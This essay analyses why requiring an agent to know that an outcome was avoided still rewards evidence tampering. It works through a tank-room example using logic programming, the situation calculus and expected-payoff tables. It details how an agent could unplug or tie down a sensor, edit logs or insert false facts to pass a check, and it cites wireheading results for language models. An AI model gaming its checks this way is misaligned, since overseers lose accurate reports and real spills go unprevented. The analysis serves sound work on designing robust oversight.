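# Why Requiring an Agent to Know It Avoided an Outcome Can Still Reward Tampering with the Evidence

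## Avoidance goals, missing facts and known negatives

An avoidance goal is an instruction that some outcome should not happen, such as a patient falling or a server running out of disk space. Such goals are awkward to check because an outcome that never happened usually leaves no trace of its own, whereas a goal to produce something leaves a product to inspect. A checking program may therefore count an outcome as avoided if it finds no record of it. An agent (here, a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal) can then pass the check by not finding out whether the outcome happened.

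The usual repair, called the epistemic fix, is to require the agent to know that the outcome did not happen. This stops ignorance from counting as success, but it also makes evidence that the outcome did not happen valuable to the agent, and false evidence may be as useful to it as true evidence. How serious this problem is depends on what "know" means and who must know. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from logic programming, a branch of computer science in which programs consist of facts and rules. Researchers in that field have long had to distinguish "not known to be true" from "known to be false".

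### The tank room

Suppose an agent runs a tank room, where it controls a pump and an inlet valve. It must fill a storage tank during each shift and has been told to avoid a spill. Nobody watches the floor, but the floor drain has a float sensor, a hollow ball on a hinged arm. The sensor sends one signal while the ball rests at the bottom and another when liquid lifts it. Once a minute, a controller logs "float down" or "float up". If no signal arrives, it logs nothing.

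The agent reasons from a knowledge base, the stored facts and rules from which it draws conclusions, and not directly from the floor or the float. At first, the knowledge base has one relevant rule, which is that if the log has a "float up" entry for a shift, there was a spill in that shift. The evidence chain runs from the world through the sensor, log and rule to a conclusion in the knowledge base. In this room the agent can reach every link, so it can unplug the sensor, tie the ball down, edit the log or add a rule. A well-run plant would lock some of these away from it.

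### What a missing fact means

Suppose the shift ends and the log has no "float up" entry. In ordinary logic, the agent cannot derive that there was a spill on the floor, and it has no rule for deriving that there wasn't one, so the correct answer is "I don't know".

People often answer "no" when they have no record of a fact, and often with good reason. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Defaults*, a set of lecture slides on knowledge representation, give the example of a flight guide that lists direct flights from Cleveland to Toronto and from Toronto to North Bay. The guide doesn't state that there is no direct flight from Cleveland to North Bay, but a traveller who finds none listed concludes that none exists. The logician Raymond Reiter had observed that there are usually many more negative facts than positive ones, which makes it practical to list only the positive ones. He called this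 convention the closed-world assumption, under which whatever the agent cannot derive from the knowledge base is taken to be false.

The exact definition takes two steps. Write $KB \models p$ for "p follows from the knowledge base". First collect the negation of every simple statement that does not follow:

$$Negs = \{\neg p : p \text{ is a simple statement and } KB \not\models p\}$$

A sentence then counts as a conclusion if it follows from the knowledge base and *Negs* together. Brachman and Levesque point out that this amounts to assuming complete knowledge. For any sentence without quantifiers, either the sentence or its negation now follows, so "I don't know" is no longer a possible answer.

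Closed-world conclusions can also vanish when the knowledge base grows. If the knowledge base contains only p, the closed-world assumption gives "not q", but adding q removes that conclusion. Removing facts, however, never makes a new statement derivable, as long as the rules contain no "not derivable" conditions. An agent that succeeds whenever "spill" is underivable therefore never does worse with fewer facts, and the safest log it could have is an empty one.

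Suppose the agent has only partial information. Tanks A and B drain past the same float, so a "float up" entry supports only the conclusion that A or B leaked, and the agent can derive neither "A leaked" nor "B leaked". If it has separate instructions to avoid a leak from each tank, and checks each by looking for the matching statement, it passes both checks even though its knowledge base entails that it failed at least one instruction. Under the full closed-world assumption, *Negs* contains both denials, which together contradict the conclusion that A or B leaked. Brachman and Levesque describe a more cautious version that withholds the denials in cases like this one.

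Logic programs usually reach negative conclusions through negation as failure, which means they conclude "not X" when the attempt to derive X fails. Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski, in *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*, trace the name to Keith Clark's account of logic programs, in which a program may conclude "not X" once its attempts to prove X have run out after finitely many steps. The inference is not valid in classical logic. Schlipf, in *Formalizing a logic for logic programming*, objects that inferring a statement is false requires demonstrating its falsity, and that failing to demonstrate its truth does not do this. He grants that the inference has a natural appeal because much common-sense reasoning works this way.

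Inferring that something is false because it is missing from the knowledge base is safe only if it would have been recorded had it been true. Airlines want their flights in the guide, so a flight that isn't listed probably doesn't exist. In the tank room, the inference assumes that any spill would have produced a "float up" entry, and the agent can make that assumption false by pulling a plug.

An absence goal is an avoidance goal that counts as met when the agent cannot derive the outcome. An agent with this goal might unplug the sensor, open the valve all the way and overfill the tank. The float rises, but no signal reaches the controller and the log stays blank. The agent searches for a derivation of "spill", finds none, and by its own standard has avoided a spill. It need not have intended this result, since a plug that worked loose would have led to the same verdict. That is already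 a reason to distrust the standard, but an agent that chooses among plans can also pick one because it disconnects the sensor.

### "No train in the knowledge base" and "no train"

An example that logic programmers credit to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, shows the same mistake without any tampering. A driver may cross a railway track if no train is coming. With negation as failure, the rule becomes: cross if you cannot derive that a train is coming. Alferes and colleagues object that such a rule would send the driver across even if he or she had not bothered to look around at all. The rule they want requires the driver to establish first that there is no train. In the notation of logic programs the two rules differ by a single symbol:

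- `cross :- not train.` (cross if the attempt to derive "train" fails)
- `cross :- -train.` (cross if "there is no train" is itself derivable)

The minus sign stands for strong negation, under which "X is false" holds only if the agent derives that X is false. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a negation of this kind to logic programming because earlier programs could not deal directly with incomplete information. They called it classical negation, a name that Alferes and colleagues consider somewhat unfortunate. Strong negation allows a statement to be neither true nor false, which classical logic does not. Alferes and colleagues give the example of an employer who hires candidates known to be qualified, rejects those known to be unqualified, and interviews the rest, a group that would be empty if every candidate had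 to fall into one of the first two.

The only constraint on strong negation is that a statement and its strong negation cannot both hold, so both may be missing. Strong negation is more demanding than negation as failure. Alferes and colleagues prove that whenever the strong negation of a statement holds, negation as failure holds for it as well, but a program that fails to derive the statement has not established its strong negation. A driver who keeps his eyes on the dashboard satisfies only the careless rule, while knowing that there is no train would satisfy both crossing rules.

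### Three ways to write the epistemic fix

The most direct version of the fix requires the agent to derive a strongly negated fact, `-spill`, to meet its goal. This takes a new rule, such as "if the log has a 'float down' entry for every minute of the shift, there was no spill." Unplugging the sensor no longer meets the goal, because blank minutes don't satisfy the rule. But the agent can still satisfy it by tying the ball to the bottom of the drain, so that the sensor logs "float down" even during a spill.

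| Floor and sensor | What the agent derives | Absence goal | Goal of deriving `-spill` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, working sensor | no spill | met | met |
| Wet floor, working sensor | spill | failed | failed |
| Wet floor, unplugged sensor | neither | met | failed |
| Wet floor, float tied down | no spill | met | met |

A strongly negated fact can itself rest on a mere absence of information. Lifschitz (2019), in the draft textbook *Answer Set Programming*, recommends strong negation for separating what is known to be false from what is unknown. In his example of an election with five candidates, two have won, two have lost, and the status of the fifth is undecided. But he also shows that a programmer can write the closed-world assumption as a rule of the form `-p(X) :- ..., not p(X)`, where the dots describe the range of cases. One of his programs uses such a rule to find the whole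 numbers that are not the sum of three squares. The program has already generated every number in its range that is such a sum, so a number's absence from that set amounts to a proof. In the tank room, however, the same rule would let the agent derive `-spill` from a blank log, so unplugging the sensor would still satisfy the requirement to derive the negative fact. Whether that requirement prevents tampering therefore depends on the rules used to derive the fact.

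Another version uses a knowledge operator. Gelfond (1994), in *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information*, added an operator K to logic programs, where KF means that a reasoner with a given set of premises knows F to be true. The two goals then differ in where the negation goes. An absence goal is ¬K(spill), meaning that the agent does not know of a spill, while the epistemic fix is K(¬spill), meaning that the agent knows there was none. But K depends only on the reasoner's premises. If those include "float down" because a piece of string is holding the float down, K(¬spill) can follow from them just as it would if the floor were dry.

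Operators of this sort can go wrong even with no string involved. Brachman and Levesque discuss a related logic of belief in which a knowledge base may contain the rule "if I believe p, then p". The standard definition in that logic permits two complete sets of beliefs: one without p, and one with both p and the belief that p, where the only support for p is that the agent believes it. If p is "the floor is dry", the second set lets the agent meet its goal just by believing the floor is dry. Logicians have proposed stricter definitions that rule out beliefs with no outside support, and a designer who writes the fix this way will want one of them.

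Many agents work with degrees of belief instead of derivations, and for them the natural version is a probability threshold. The goal might count as met if the probability of no spill, given the evidence, is at least 0.99. Suppose one shift in twenty has ended in a spill. An agent that unplugs the sensor and fills the tank as usual is left with a 0.95 probability of no spill, so it fails. But if only one shift in 500 has ended in a spill, the same agent starts at 0.998 and passes without checking anything. The threshold excludes ignorance only if it is higher than the probability the agent would have assigned anyway. It may not be for rare accidents, which are the ones people most want an agent to rule out.

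One remedy is to measure the amount of evidence separately from its direction. Non-Axiomatic Logic, a system for reasoning with limited knowledge, does this by giving each statement a frequency and a confidence. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) defines frequency as the share of the evidence that is positive, and confidence as $w/(w+k)$, where $w$ is the total amount of evidence and $k$ is a constant, usually 1. A statement outside the system's memory is unknown and has confidence 0, while a totally false statement has frequency 0 and confidence above 0. If each reading of the float counts as one piece of evidence about a spill, a blank log gives confidence 0 and nine dry readings give 0.9. A goal that required low frequency and high confidence for "spill" would therefore reject ignorance, however rare spills are. It would not reject a tied-down float, which keeps producing dry readings and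 so raises confidence.

Xu addresses a different confusion about avoidance, between avoiding an event G and pursuing the event not-G. Earlier systems built on Non-Axiomatic Logic commonly represented both in the same way. In his example, pressing a button while a light is on leads to hurt with frequency 0.7, but pressing the button in general is followed by no hurt with frequency 0.9. The sensible behaviour is to leave the button alone when the light is on and not to bother with it otherwise. A system that pursues "no hurt" treats pressing as a means to it, so it presses when the light is off and, since 0.9 outweighs 0.7, may also press when the light is on. Xu therefore introduces anti-goals, which are events to avoid, and the system also avoids their likely causes. An action counts as prevention only on contrastive evidence, meaning that the bad event follows without the action and does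 not follow with it. The new rules produced the intended behaviour in four deliberately tiny cases. This shows that the rules are compatible but reveals little about how a full-scale system would behave. Xu does not discuss tampering, but the distinction is relevant to it. The epistemic fix deliberately turns an avoidance goal into the pursuit of "no spill, and known", so any action that leads to that state, including the use of string, gains support as a means.

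### Two senses of "know"

All these versions use the word "know" or something close to it, and the word has two senses that can differ when someone has tampered with the records. In everyday speech and in most philosophy, knowledge is factive, meaning that if somebody knows that X, then X is true. A person who was certain that the floor was dry, and then stepped in a puddle, did not know it was dry. The other sense is recorded knowledge, which is whatever the knowledge base contains or derives, true or not. Programmers routinely use "know" this way without harm, because they normally have no reason to think that anyone has been interfering with the records.

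It also matters who or what the evaluator is, meaning the party or program whose knowledge decides. The evaluator may be the agent at the moment it chooses what to do. An agent that ties down the float knows it has done so, and if that fact goes into its knowledge base along with the dry readings, a sensible rule should stop it from concluding anything from the readings. The evaluator may instead be the same agent at the end of the shift, reading the log with no memory of tying down the float, or an overseer, such as a shift manager who sees the log and never visits the room. The agent can fool its later self or the manager without being fooled itself. To pass a check on its own present beliefs, it would have to lose track of its tampering or lack any rule connecting the tampering to the readings.

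The logicians above were writing about incomplete information, not about agents with an interest in falsifying it, but their terms help state the limits of the epistemic fix. Evidence tampering means changing a link of the evidence chain so that it no longer tracks the outcome. Tampering can get a false claim recorded, but it can't make the claim known in the factive sense. If the floor is wet, nobody can know that it is dry, whatever the floats and log entries show. A manager who tells the agent to make sure it knows there was no spill has the factive sense in mind, but a program that looks for `-spill` in a knowledge base checks only whether the claim is recorded. If the agent's success depends on that program, a tied-down float over a wet floor passes the check just as a dry floor does, and the agent's choice between them will depend on how hard each is to bring about.

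## How an agent comes to record that something did not happen

Each step in the tank room's evidence chain uses only the previous step's result, so an early false result carries through to the end. The table shows the chain under the stricter rule, which lets the agent derive `-spill` only from a log with a "float down" entry for every minute of the shift.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the step assumes | One way to corrupt it |
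|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | the state of the floor | an "up" or "down" signal | every spill reaches the drain, and the ball moves freely | string holds the ball down, so a wet floor gives a "down" signal |
| Log | one signal a minute | an entry with a time | the controller writes what it receives, and entries stay as written | the agent changes "float up" to "float down" |
| Rule | the entries for the shift | `-spill`, or nothing | a full set of "float down" entries really does rule out a spill | the agent adds a rule that gives `-spill` after any shift |
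| Goal test | the knowledge base | met or failed | `-spill` is there because a sound rule produced it | the agent types `-spill` into the knowledge base |

Corrupting one step leaves everything upstream of it unchanged. If the agent types in `-spill` after a wet shift, the log still has its "float up" entries, and anyone who opens it will find the contradiction. Even if the agent also edits the log, the ball is still floating. Tampering near the end of the chain therefore tends to be easier both to do and to expose. But a goal test that reads only the knowledge base detects none of the four corruptions.

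The agent can also act on the floor, before the chain begins. The manager wants it to keep the liquid in the tank. Mopping is a more awkward case. If the ball rises and the agent mops fast enough for it to drop before the next log entry, the log shows only "float down" entries for a shift that had a spill. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything, because the log records one instant per minute while the instruction covered the whole shift.

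### Coverage, accuracy and retention

Concluding that something happened takes much less evidence than concluding that it didn't. If the room had three drains with a float in each, an eight-hour shift would produce 1,440 log entries. One correct "float up" entry establishes a spill, but "no spill anywhere" depends on all 1,440 entries and on there being no fourth place where liquid could collect. In logical notation, $\neg\exists x\,\exists t\; Spill(x,t)$ is equivalent to $\forall x\,\forall t\; \neg Spill(x,t)$, which is a claim about every place $x$ and every time $t$.

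For evidence to support the claim that something did not happen, the sensors must cover every relevant place at every relevant time, their readings must be accurate, and the records must remain unchanged until the agent draws its conclusion.

A single observation can fail in both coverage and accuracy. *Sensor Fusion in the Epistemic Situation Calculus* (Schwering, Niemueller and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot with a camera looking at a table that holds a coffee pot, a pack of sugar and a mug. The robot doesn't see the sugar because the pot hides it, which is a gap in coverage. It sees the mug but mistakes it for a cup because the handle is at the back, which is an error of accuracy. From another side of the table, the robot would get both right.

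Losing log entries can either block the conclusion `-spill` or produce it, depending on the rule. If the rule requires a "float down" entry for every minute, a disk fault that wipes part of the log blocks `-spill`, and the agent doesn't know whether a spill happened. If the rule requires only that no entry reads "float up", the same fault can produce `-spill` by wiping the "float up" entries.

### Rules that turn silence into a negative

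Many sensors don't report continuously. Suppose the plant replaces the minute-by-minute log with an alarm that sounds if the ball rises and is otherwise silent. The natural rule is then "no spill if no alarm was received", or as a logic program:

`-spill :- not alarm.`

Like Lifschitz's closed-world rule, this rule derives a strong negation from a failure to derive something else. An agent with the alarm unplugged therefore ends the shift with recorded knowledge that there was no spill. The epistemic fix removes the closed-world assumption from the goal, but this rule reintroduces it in how the agent acquires knowledge.

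A more careful designer might write `-spill :- alarm_working, not alarm.` The agent must then also derive `alarm_working`. If the rule for that is "the alarm works if nobody has reported a fault", the agent is again treating the absence of a report as evidence. If the agent instead tests the alarm at the start of each shift, its conclusion assumes that the alarm has not changed since the test, and the agent can then make that assumption false by tampering with the alarm.

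Xu mentions in a footnote that in reasoning systems built on Non-Axiomatic Logic, a negative observation usually comes from a failed anticipation, in which the system expected an event and did not observe it. His example has confidence 0.5, which corresponds to a single piece of evidence under the formula $w/(w+k)$ with $k=1$. If such an agent had unplugged the only sensor that could show a spill but still expected to observe one, it could count a piece of evidence against a spill each time its expectation failed. Nine such failures would give a confidence of 0.9, the same as nine genuine dry readings. So requiring high confidence rules out ignorance only if the system doesn't count its unmet expectations as observations, or counts them only when it has reason to think the sensor would have responded.

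### Keeping a record of where the records are complete

The absence of a report is sometimes informative, and an agent can keep track of when it is. Golden, Etzioni and Weld built a planner called XII around this idea and described it in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (1994). XII controlled a "softbot", a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands to the UNIX operating system. They started with the problem of goals that cover every member of a group, such as moving all the widgets to the warehouse. A planner that doesn't assume its information is complete has no obvious way to tell when it has moved the last widget.

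The agent XII keeps two databases. The first holds facts, each marked true or false. The second holds statements of local closed-world information (LCW), which record where the first database is complete. $LCW(\Phi)$ means that every true instance of $\Phi$ is in the first database. To find out whether a statement is true, XII looks for it in the first database. If the statement is missing, XII checks whether the second database implies that the first contains every true fact of that kind. If so, XII concludes that the statement is false. Otherwise, it treats the statement as unknown.

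The agent can get these completeness statements by sensing or by changing the world. The UNIX command `ls -a` lists all the files in a directory, so after running it the agent can record which files it found and that there are no others. Golden and colleagues stress that this is not a closed-world assumption, because the agent has executed an action whose result is exhaustive. The agent can also delete every file in a directory, and it then knows the directory is empty, whatever it knew beforehand. The tank-room equivalent would be to empty the tanks and shut off the inlet before the shift. That is an honest way to know that nothing will spill, but it rules out filling the tank.

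An agent's knowledge can also stop being complete. If the agent knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one of them, it no longer knows that file's length, which the paper calls information loss. If a new file arrives, the agent may not know its length, and this is domain growth. XII treats both as threats to its plan. It can reorder the steps so that the loss or growth happens after it has used the information, or it can restore the missing knowledge, for example by checking the length of the new file. In the tank room, unplugging a float would be information loss, and installing another tank beside a drain with no float would be domain growth.

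XII can therefore represent unplugging the sensor, as long as the designer describes it as an action that makes the state of the floor unknown. The planner would then stop treating its information as complete, and a missing "spill" would count as unknown rather than false. The designer could also give the reading action a precondition that the ball moves freely, much as XII's description of `ls` requires a readable directory. But someone has to include these effects and preconditions in the action descriptions. XII assumes that its information is correct and that no hidden outside events invalidate it. The full softbot relied less on these assumptions, since it gave its beliefs expiry times and could recover from some errors. If the description of tying down the ball omits the effect on the readings, the planner will accept "float down" as accurate and record complete information that is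 false.

Schwering and colleagues handle completeness differently. After looking at the table from enough angles, their robot performs an action called `close`, which has no physical effect. From then on, it believes that the only objects on the table are those it already believes are there. It can revoke this step if more objects turn up. The logic doesn't require the robot to look at anything before performing `close`, but a designer can add that precondition. The tank room would need it, because an agent that wanted only to believe there had been no spill could otherwise perform `close` as soon as the shift began.

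### Sensing as an action

The situation calculus is a logic for describing how actions change the world. A situation is a history that starts from an initial situation, and $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results from performing action $a$ in situation $s$. In 1993, Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque extended the calculus to cover actions that change what an agent knows. Scherl, Lespérance and colleagues explain the extension in *How to Execute a Conditional?* using the example of an agent making a three-egg omelette from eggs that may be bad. The agent can inspect an egg in a bowl or sniff it.

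The extension adds a relation $K(s',s)$, which holds if the agent in situation $s$ might, for all it knows, be in $s'$. The agent knows something if it is true in every such $s'$, and sensing works by eliminating possibilities. For inspecting a bowl, with the name of the bowl left out, the axiom is:

$$K(s'', do(inspect, s)) \equiv \exists s'\,[K(s', s) \wedge s'' = do(inspect, s') \wedge Poss(inspect, s') \wedge (Bad(s) \equiv Bad(s'))]$$

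$Poss$ means that the action is possible. The last condition keeps only those situations the agent thought it might be in that agree with the real one about the egg. Under this axiom an inspection cannot give the wrong answer. Thielscher's *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot* makes the matching assumption explicit in a related logic, with an axiom that the actual state of the world is always among those the robot considers possible. In these systems, then, an agent can know only what is true, because the axioms stipulate it.

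It might seem that a formalism like this has no room for tampering, but it has some. Scherl and colleagues note that inspecting may require adequate lighting, and that sniffing may require the agent not to have a cold. Unplugging the float can work like switching off the light: it makes the sensing action impossible, and the agent learns nothing. Tying down the ball takes a different axiom, since the reading still arrives. The formalism lets a designer attach a formula of this sort to the sensing action:

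$$(Wet(s) \wedge Free(s)) \equiv (Wet(s') \wedge Free(s'))$$

The agent now learns only whether both the floor is wet and the ball is free. Once it has tied down the ball, the answer is "no" in every situation it considers possible, wet or dry, so the reading rules nothing out and the agent does not come to know that the floor is dry.

That result protects the agent from being fooled by its own string, but it relies on the agent knowing what it did. In Scherl and Levesque's version, the agent always knows which action has just taken place. The basic situation calculus also has no hidden outside actions, which Brachman and Levesque list as one of its limitations, so no one else can interfere unseen. Thielscher relaxes the knowledge requirement a little by separating what an action does from what the robot knows about its effects. One of his robots can see a closed door but does not know that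 the button beside it would open the door. Similarly, a robot might not know whether its cleaning routine jams the float. But it could not be wrongly certain that the routine is harmless, because the actual state must always be among those it considers possible.

Schwering and colleagues' logic allows that kind of error. They write one theory of how the sensors behave and another of how the agent believes they behave, and the two may differ. The first could allow a "float down" reading when the floor is wet while the second rules this out, so the agent would believe the floor was dry after such a reading. They say they use "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably, so their K operator stands for recorded knowledge.

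### Knowing whether, and knowing that not

The omelette agent's goal also differs from the epistemic fix in a way that affects tampering. Before it decides whether to throw out an egg, the agent plans to find out *whether* the egg is bad:

$$Kwhether(P, s) = Knows(P, s) \vee Knows(\neg P, s)$$

An agent with this goal in the tank room has no reason to tie down the ball, because a "wet" reading would satisfy the goal as well as a "dry" one. The epistemic fix accepts only the second half of the formula, which makes "dry" readings especially valuable to the agent.

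Even a neutral goal of this kind does not settle what the agent may change in order to find out. Scherl and colleagues point out that an agent may have to alter the world before it can sense anything. Their minimal requirement is that the answer about the original situation stays recoverable. For example, if the agent knows that two files either both contain the word "theorem" or both lack it, it may delete one and search the other. Mopping the floor before checking it fails this requirement unless some other trace of the spill remains, because the question is whether there was a spill before the mopping.

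### Noisy sensors

Real sensors make mistakes without any help. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1999), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, a paper that first appeared in a preliminary version in 1995, extend Scherl and Levesque's approach to cover them. A sensing action now involves two values, the reading and the true value. The agent chooses neither and sees only the reading. Each situation $s'$ that the agent considers possible has a weight $p(s',s)$, and the agent's degree of belief in a statement is the share of the total weight held by situations where the statement is true:

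$$Bel(\phi, s) = \frac{\sum_{s':\,\phi(s')} p(s', s)}{\sum_{s'} p(s', s)}$$

When the agent acts, each situation's weight carries over, multiplied by the likelihood $\ell(a,s')$ that the action would have gone that way in that situation. If the world does not change and the reading depends only on the true value, this gives the same answer as Bayes' rule.

In this framework, an agent can be highly confident of something without knowing it. In one of the paper's examples, a sensor is never off by more than 2 units, and its readings all fall between 2.8 and 3.1. The agent then knows only that the true value lies between 1.1 and 4.8. Further readings of 3 leave that range unchanged, but they raise the agent's confidence that the value is near 3. Likewise, if a float in the tank room can always fail to rise, however rarely, no number of "down" readings gives the agent strict knowledge that the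 floor is dry. A designer who requires knowledge in this sense has set a goal that the agent can't meet with that float alone, and will probably settle for a probability threshold.

Bacchus and colleagues also show why an agent should reason from the fact that it observed something, and not only from the content of the observation. In their example, a room may contain a book, and a sensor can detect the book only if the light is on. All four combinations of book and light start out equally likely. If the sensor detects the book, the light must be on, so the agent should assign probability 1 to the light being on. If the agent conditioned only on the book being in the room, that probability would stay at 1/2.

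In the same example, suppose the sensor gives no signal if there is no book or the room is dark. Silence is then consistent with three of the four combinations of book and light, and two of those have no book, so the agent should raise its probability of "no book" from 1/2 to 2/3. If the agent switched off the light itself, the sensor was certain to be silent whether or not there was a book, so the probability stays at 1/2.

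An action that alters the sensor fits into this framework without any new machinery. Let $Stuck(s)$ mean that the ball cannot rise. An ordinary axiom describes how it changes:

$$Stuck(do(a,s)) \equiv a = tie \,\vee\, a = snag \,\vee\, (Stuck(s) \wedge a \neq untie)$$

The likelihood of a "down" reading is then 1 if the ball is stuck or the floor is dry, and 0 otherwise. The action $snag$ models accidents. Bacchus and colleagues let a designer declare two actions observationally indistinguishable, so that the agent can't tell which took place. For example, cleaning the float might snag it one time in ten, and the agent couldn't tell when it had.

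Suppose one shift in twenty at a plant has a spill. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume a spill wets the floor for the whole shift. The float never gives a false alarm.

| What the agent believes about the float | Belief in "no spill" after one "down" reading | After 480 "down" readings |
|---|---|---|
| it misses a spill one minute in ten, independently each minute | 0.995 | almost exactly 1 |
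| it has a one-in-ten chance of being stuck all shift, and otherwise works | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| it is certainly stuck, because the agent tied it down | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Repeated readings help only if their errors are independent. A stuck ball makes the same error every minute, so after the first "down" reading the other 479 add nothing. An agent that wrongly treats them as independent will become almost certain from what is really one observation. The agent that cleaned its float would still pass a threshold of 0.99, but the one that tied the ball down and reasons correctly about having done so would not.

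Because a situation is a whole history of actions, the framework can also describe sensors for which the likelihood of a reading depends on earlier readings, such as a float that sticks after its first wetting. Forgetting is harder to describe. Bacchus and colleagues note that the situation calculus implicitly assumes an agent remembers all its actions, apart from differences it could not observe. An agent that ties down the ball in the morning and reads the log in the evening with no memory of the string violates that assumption. A designer would have to model the evening reader as a separate agent, but the paper's framework has only one agent.

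Even an agent that remembers tying down the ball will treat a "down" reading as proof of a dry floor if the designer leaves $Stuck$ out of the likelihood axiom.

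## When false evidence pays better than prevention

An agent that can tie down the float may still have no reason to. Tying it down takes effort that the agent could spend on keeping the floor dry instead. Its choice depends on how much effort each option takes and on what the goal test rewards. The numbers used here to illustrate this trade-off don't come from a real plant.

### Four options, scored three ways

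Suppose that meeting the goal is worth 10 points to the agent, and that it picks the option with the highest expected score after costs. It has four options for each shift:

- Careful work means filling the tank slowly and watching the valve. It costs 2 points and keeps the floor dry with probability 0.95.
- Doing nothing means filling the tank as usual, without precautions. It costs 0 points, and the floor stays dry with probability 0.6.
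- Unplugging the sensor costs 1 point. The agent takes no precautions, so the probability of a dry floor is still 0.6.
- Faking a dry reading by tying down the ball costs 2 points, again with a 0.6 probability of a dry floor.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the sensor is always right unless the agent tampers with it, that tampering always works, and that the program running the goal test checks only the knowledge base. An option's expected payoff is then 10 times its probability of passing the test, minus its cost.

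| Option | If the real outcome is scored | Absence goal | Recorded "no spill" required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | **7.5** | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Doing nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Unplugging the sensor | 5 | **9** | −1 |
| Faking a dry reading | 4 | 8 | **8** |

If the test scored the real state of the floor, tampering would only waste effort, and the agent would work carefully. Under an absence goal, unplugging the sensor and faking its reading both guarantee a pass, and the agent unplugs it because that takes less effort. The version of the epistemic fix that requires a recorded `-spill` makes unplugging certain to fail, but faking still has a payoff of 8, which is now the highest.

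With these numbers, the fix only replaces one kind of tampering with another, and the floor ends up wet in 40% of shifts either way. The manager may be worse off, because a blank log might make her suspicious, while a log full of dry readings gives her no reason to visit the tank room.

The agent also has no reason to work carefully if it fakes the reading. Once it has tied down the ball, it will pass regardless of what happens on the floor, so taking care would only lose it 2 points. The string doesn't affect the tank, but tampering still raises the risk of a spill from 5% to 40% because the agent fakes the reading instead of taking care.

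### The cost condition

Write $V$ for the value of meeting the goal, $c$ for the cost of careful work, $p$ for the probability that careful work succeeds, and $f$ for the cost of faking. Faking pays $V - f$ and careful work pays $pV - c$, so faking is better when

$$f < c + (1-p)V$$

In the tank room the right-hand side is $2 + 0.05 \times 10 = 2.5$. The term $c$ is the effort the agent saves by not working carefully. The term $(1-p)V$ is what it gains by making the reward certain, since even a careful agent has a spill in one shift out of twenty. Because of this second gain, faking can be the better choice for the agent even when it takes more effort than working carefully. If faking took 2.4 units of effort, for example, the agent would net 7.6 by faking and 7.5 by working carefully.

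Faking must also have a higher payoff than doing nothing, which it does here whenever its cost is below 4. More generally, faking is the best option when its cost is less than $V$ minus the payoff of the best honest option.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a closely related result for agents that act repeatedly. ("Wireheading" here means manipulating the process that measures reward.) Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on observations. They assume that one tampering action is always available and always produces an observed reward of 1, and that no honest action has an expected reward above some limit $r_{task} < 1$. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$, tampering at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. An honest action now, followed by the best possible future, is worth at most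 $r_{task} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{task}$, so the agent always prefers to tamper. This is the tank-room condition with $V = 1$ and no penalty for faking, because the advantage of tampering is the gap between a perfect score and the best honest one.

In the tank room, typing `-spill` straight into the knowledge base might take almost no effort. If $f = 0$, the condition holds unless careful work takes no effort and never fails. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) also models faking as effortless. Its agent chooses a hidden level of effort and then claims whether it succeeded. If nobody verifies the outcome, any positive bonus for claimed success makes it optimal to claim success, whatever happened.

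*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a similar choice by people. Applicants to a firm can improve, manipulate the features the firm looks at, or do nothing. They weigh how much each action raises their probability of acceptance against the effort it takes. By the same comparison, careful work in the tank room raises the probability of passing from 0.6 to 0.95, while faking raises it to 1 for the same effort of 2, so faking is the better choice for the agent.

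### When the fix is enough

If faking the evidence lowers the agent's payoff by 3 instead of 2, leaving 7, the agent does the careful work. The fix causes this improvement, because under an absence goal the same agent would still have unplugged the sensor for a payoff of 9. So the fix improves behaviour in this example when staying ignorant lowers the payoff by less than 2.5 and faking evidence lowers it by more. That combination is realistic, because pulling a plug is usually easier than writing 480 plausible log entries for an eight-hour shift. In this example, though, the agent can produce all 480 with one piece of string.

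The risk of getting caught works like an extra cost. *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024) includes it in a model of applicants who may either improve their qualifications over time or fake the improvement. Manipulation has a cost and a probability of detection, and the decision-maker never accepts an applicant caught manipulating. In the tank room, suppose the agent scores nothing if the manager finds the string, which happens with probability $d$. Faking then pays $(1-d)V - f$, and the condition becomes

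$$f < c + (1-p-d)V$$

A detection probability above 0.05 makes careful work the better choice. If the manager looks only at the floor and wouldn't notice a tied-down ball, she catches the agent only when the floor is wet, so she needs to inspect more than one shift in eight. These requirements are modest, but in this example faking is only half a point better than honesty.

A designer might also make the goal less valuable, which shrinks $(1-p)V$ but also weakens the incentive to work carefully. Careful work beats doing nothing only if $(0.95 - 0.6)V$ is more than 2, which requires $V$ to be above about 5.7. If faking costs 2.4, careful work beats faking when $V$ is below 8, so the agent will work carefully for any value between 5.7 and 8. If faking costs 2, as in the table, no value works. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) describes a similar tension, in which a designer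 decides how much weight to give a measure that people can distort. A government that wants to spare citizens the effort of gaming an eligibility rule will reduce the weight, while a school that wants students to study for a test will increase it.

### Why hard tasks are most exposed

The harder the task, the more effort an agent can put into producing false evidence and still find it worthwhile. The table below keeps the value of the goal at 10 and varies the task.

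| Job | Cost of care | Chance that care works | Chance of a dry floor without care | Best honest payoff | Faking is best if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| As above | 2 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Hard | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 |
| Impossible | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent with the easy job would not bother with the string, but one with the impossible job cannot score honestly and would gain nearly the full value of the goal by faking. This is awkward for designers, who tend to want the strongest assurance about the tasks that are hardest to do well.

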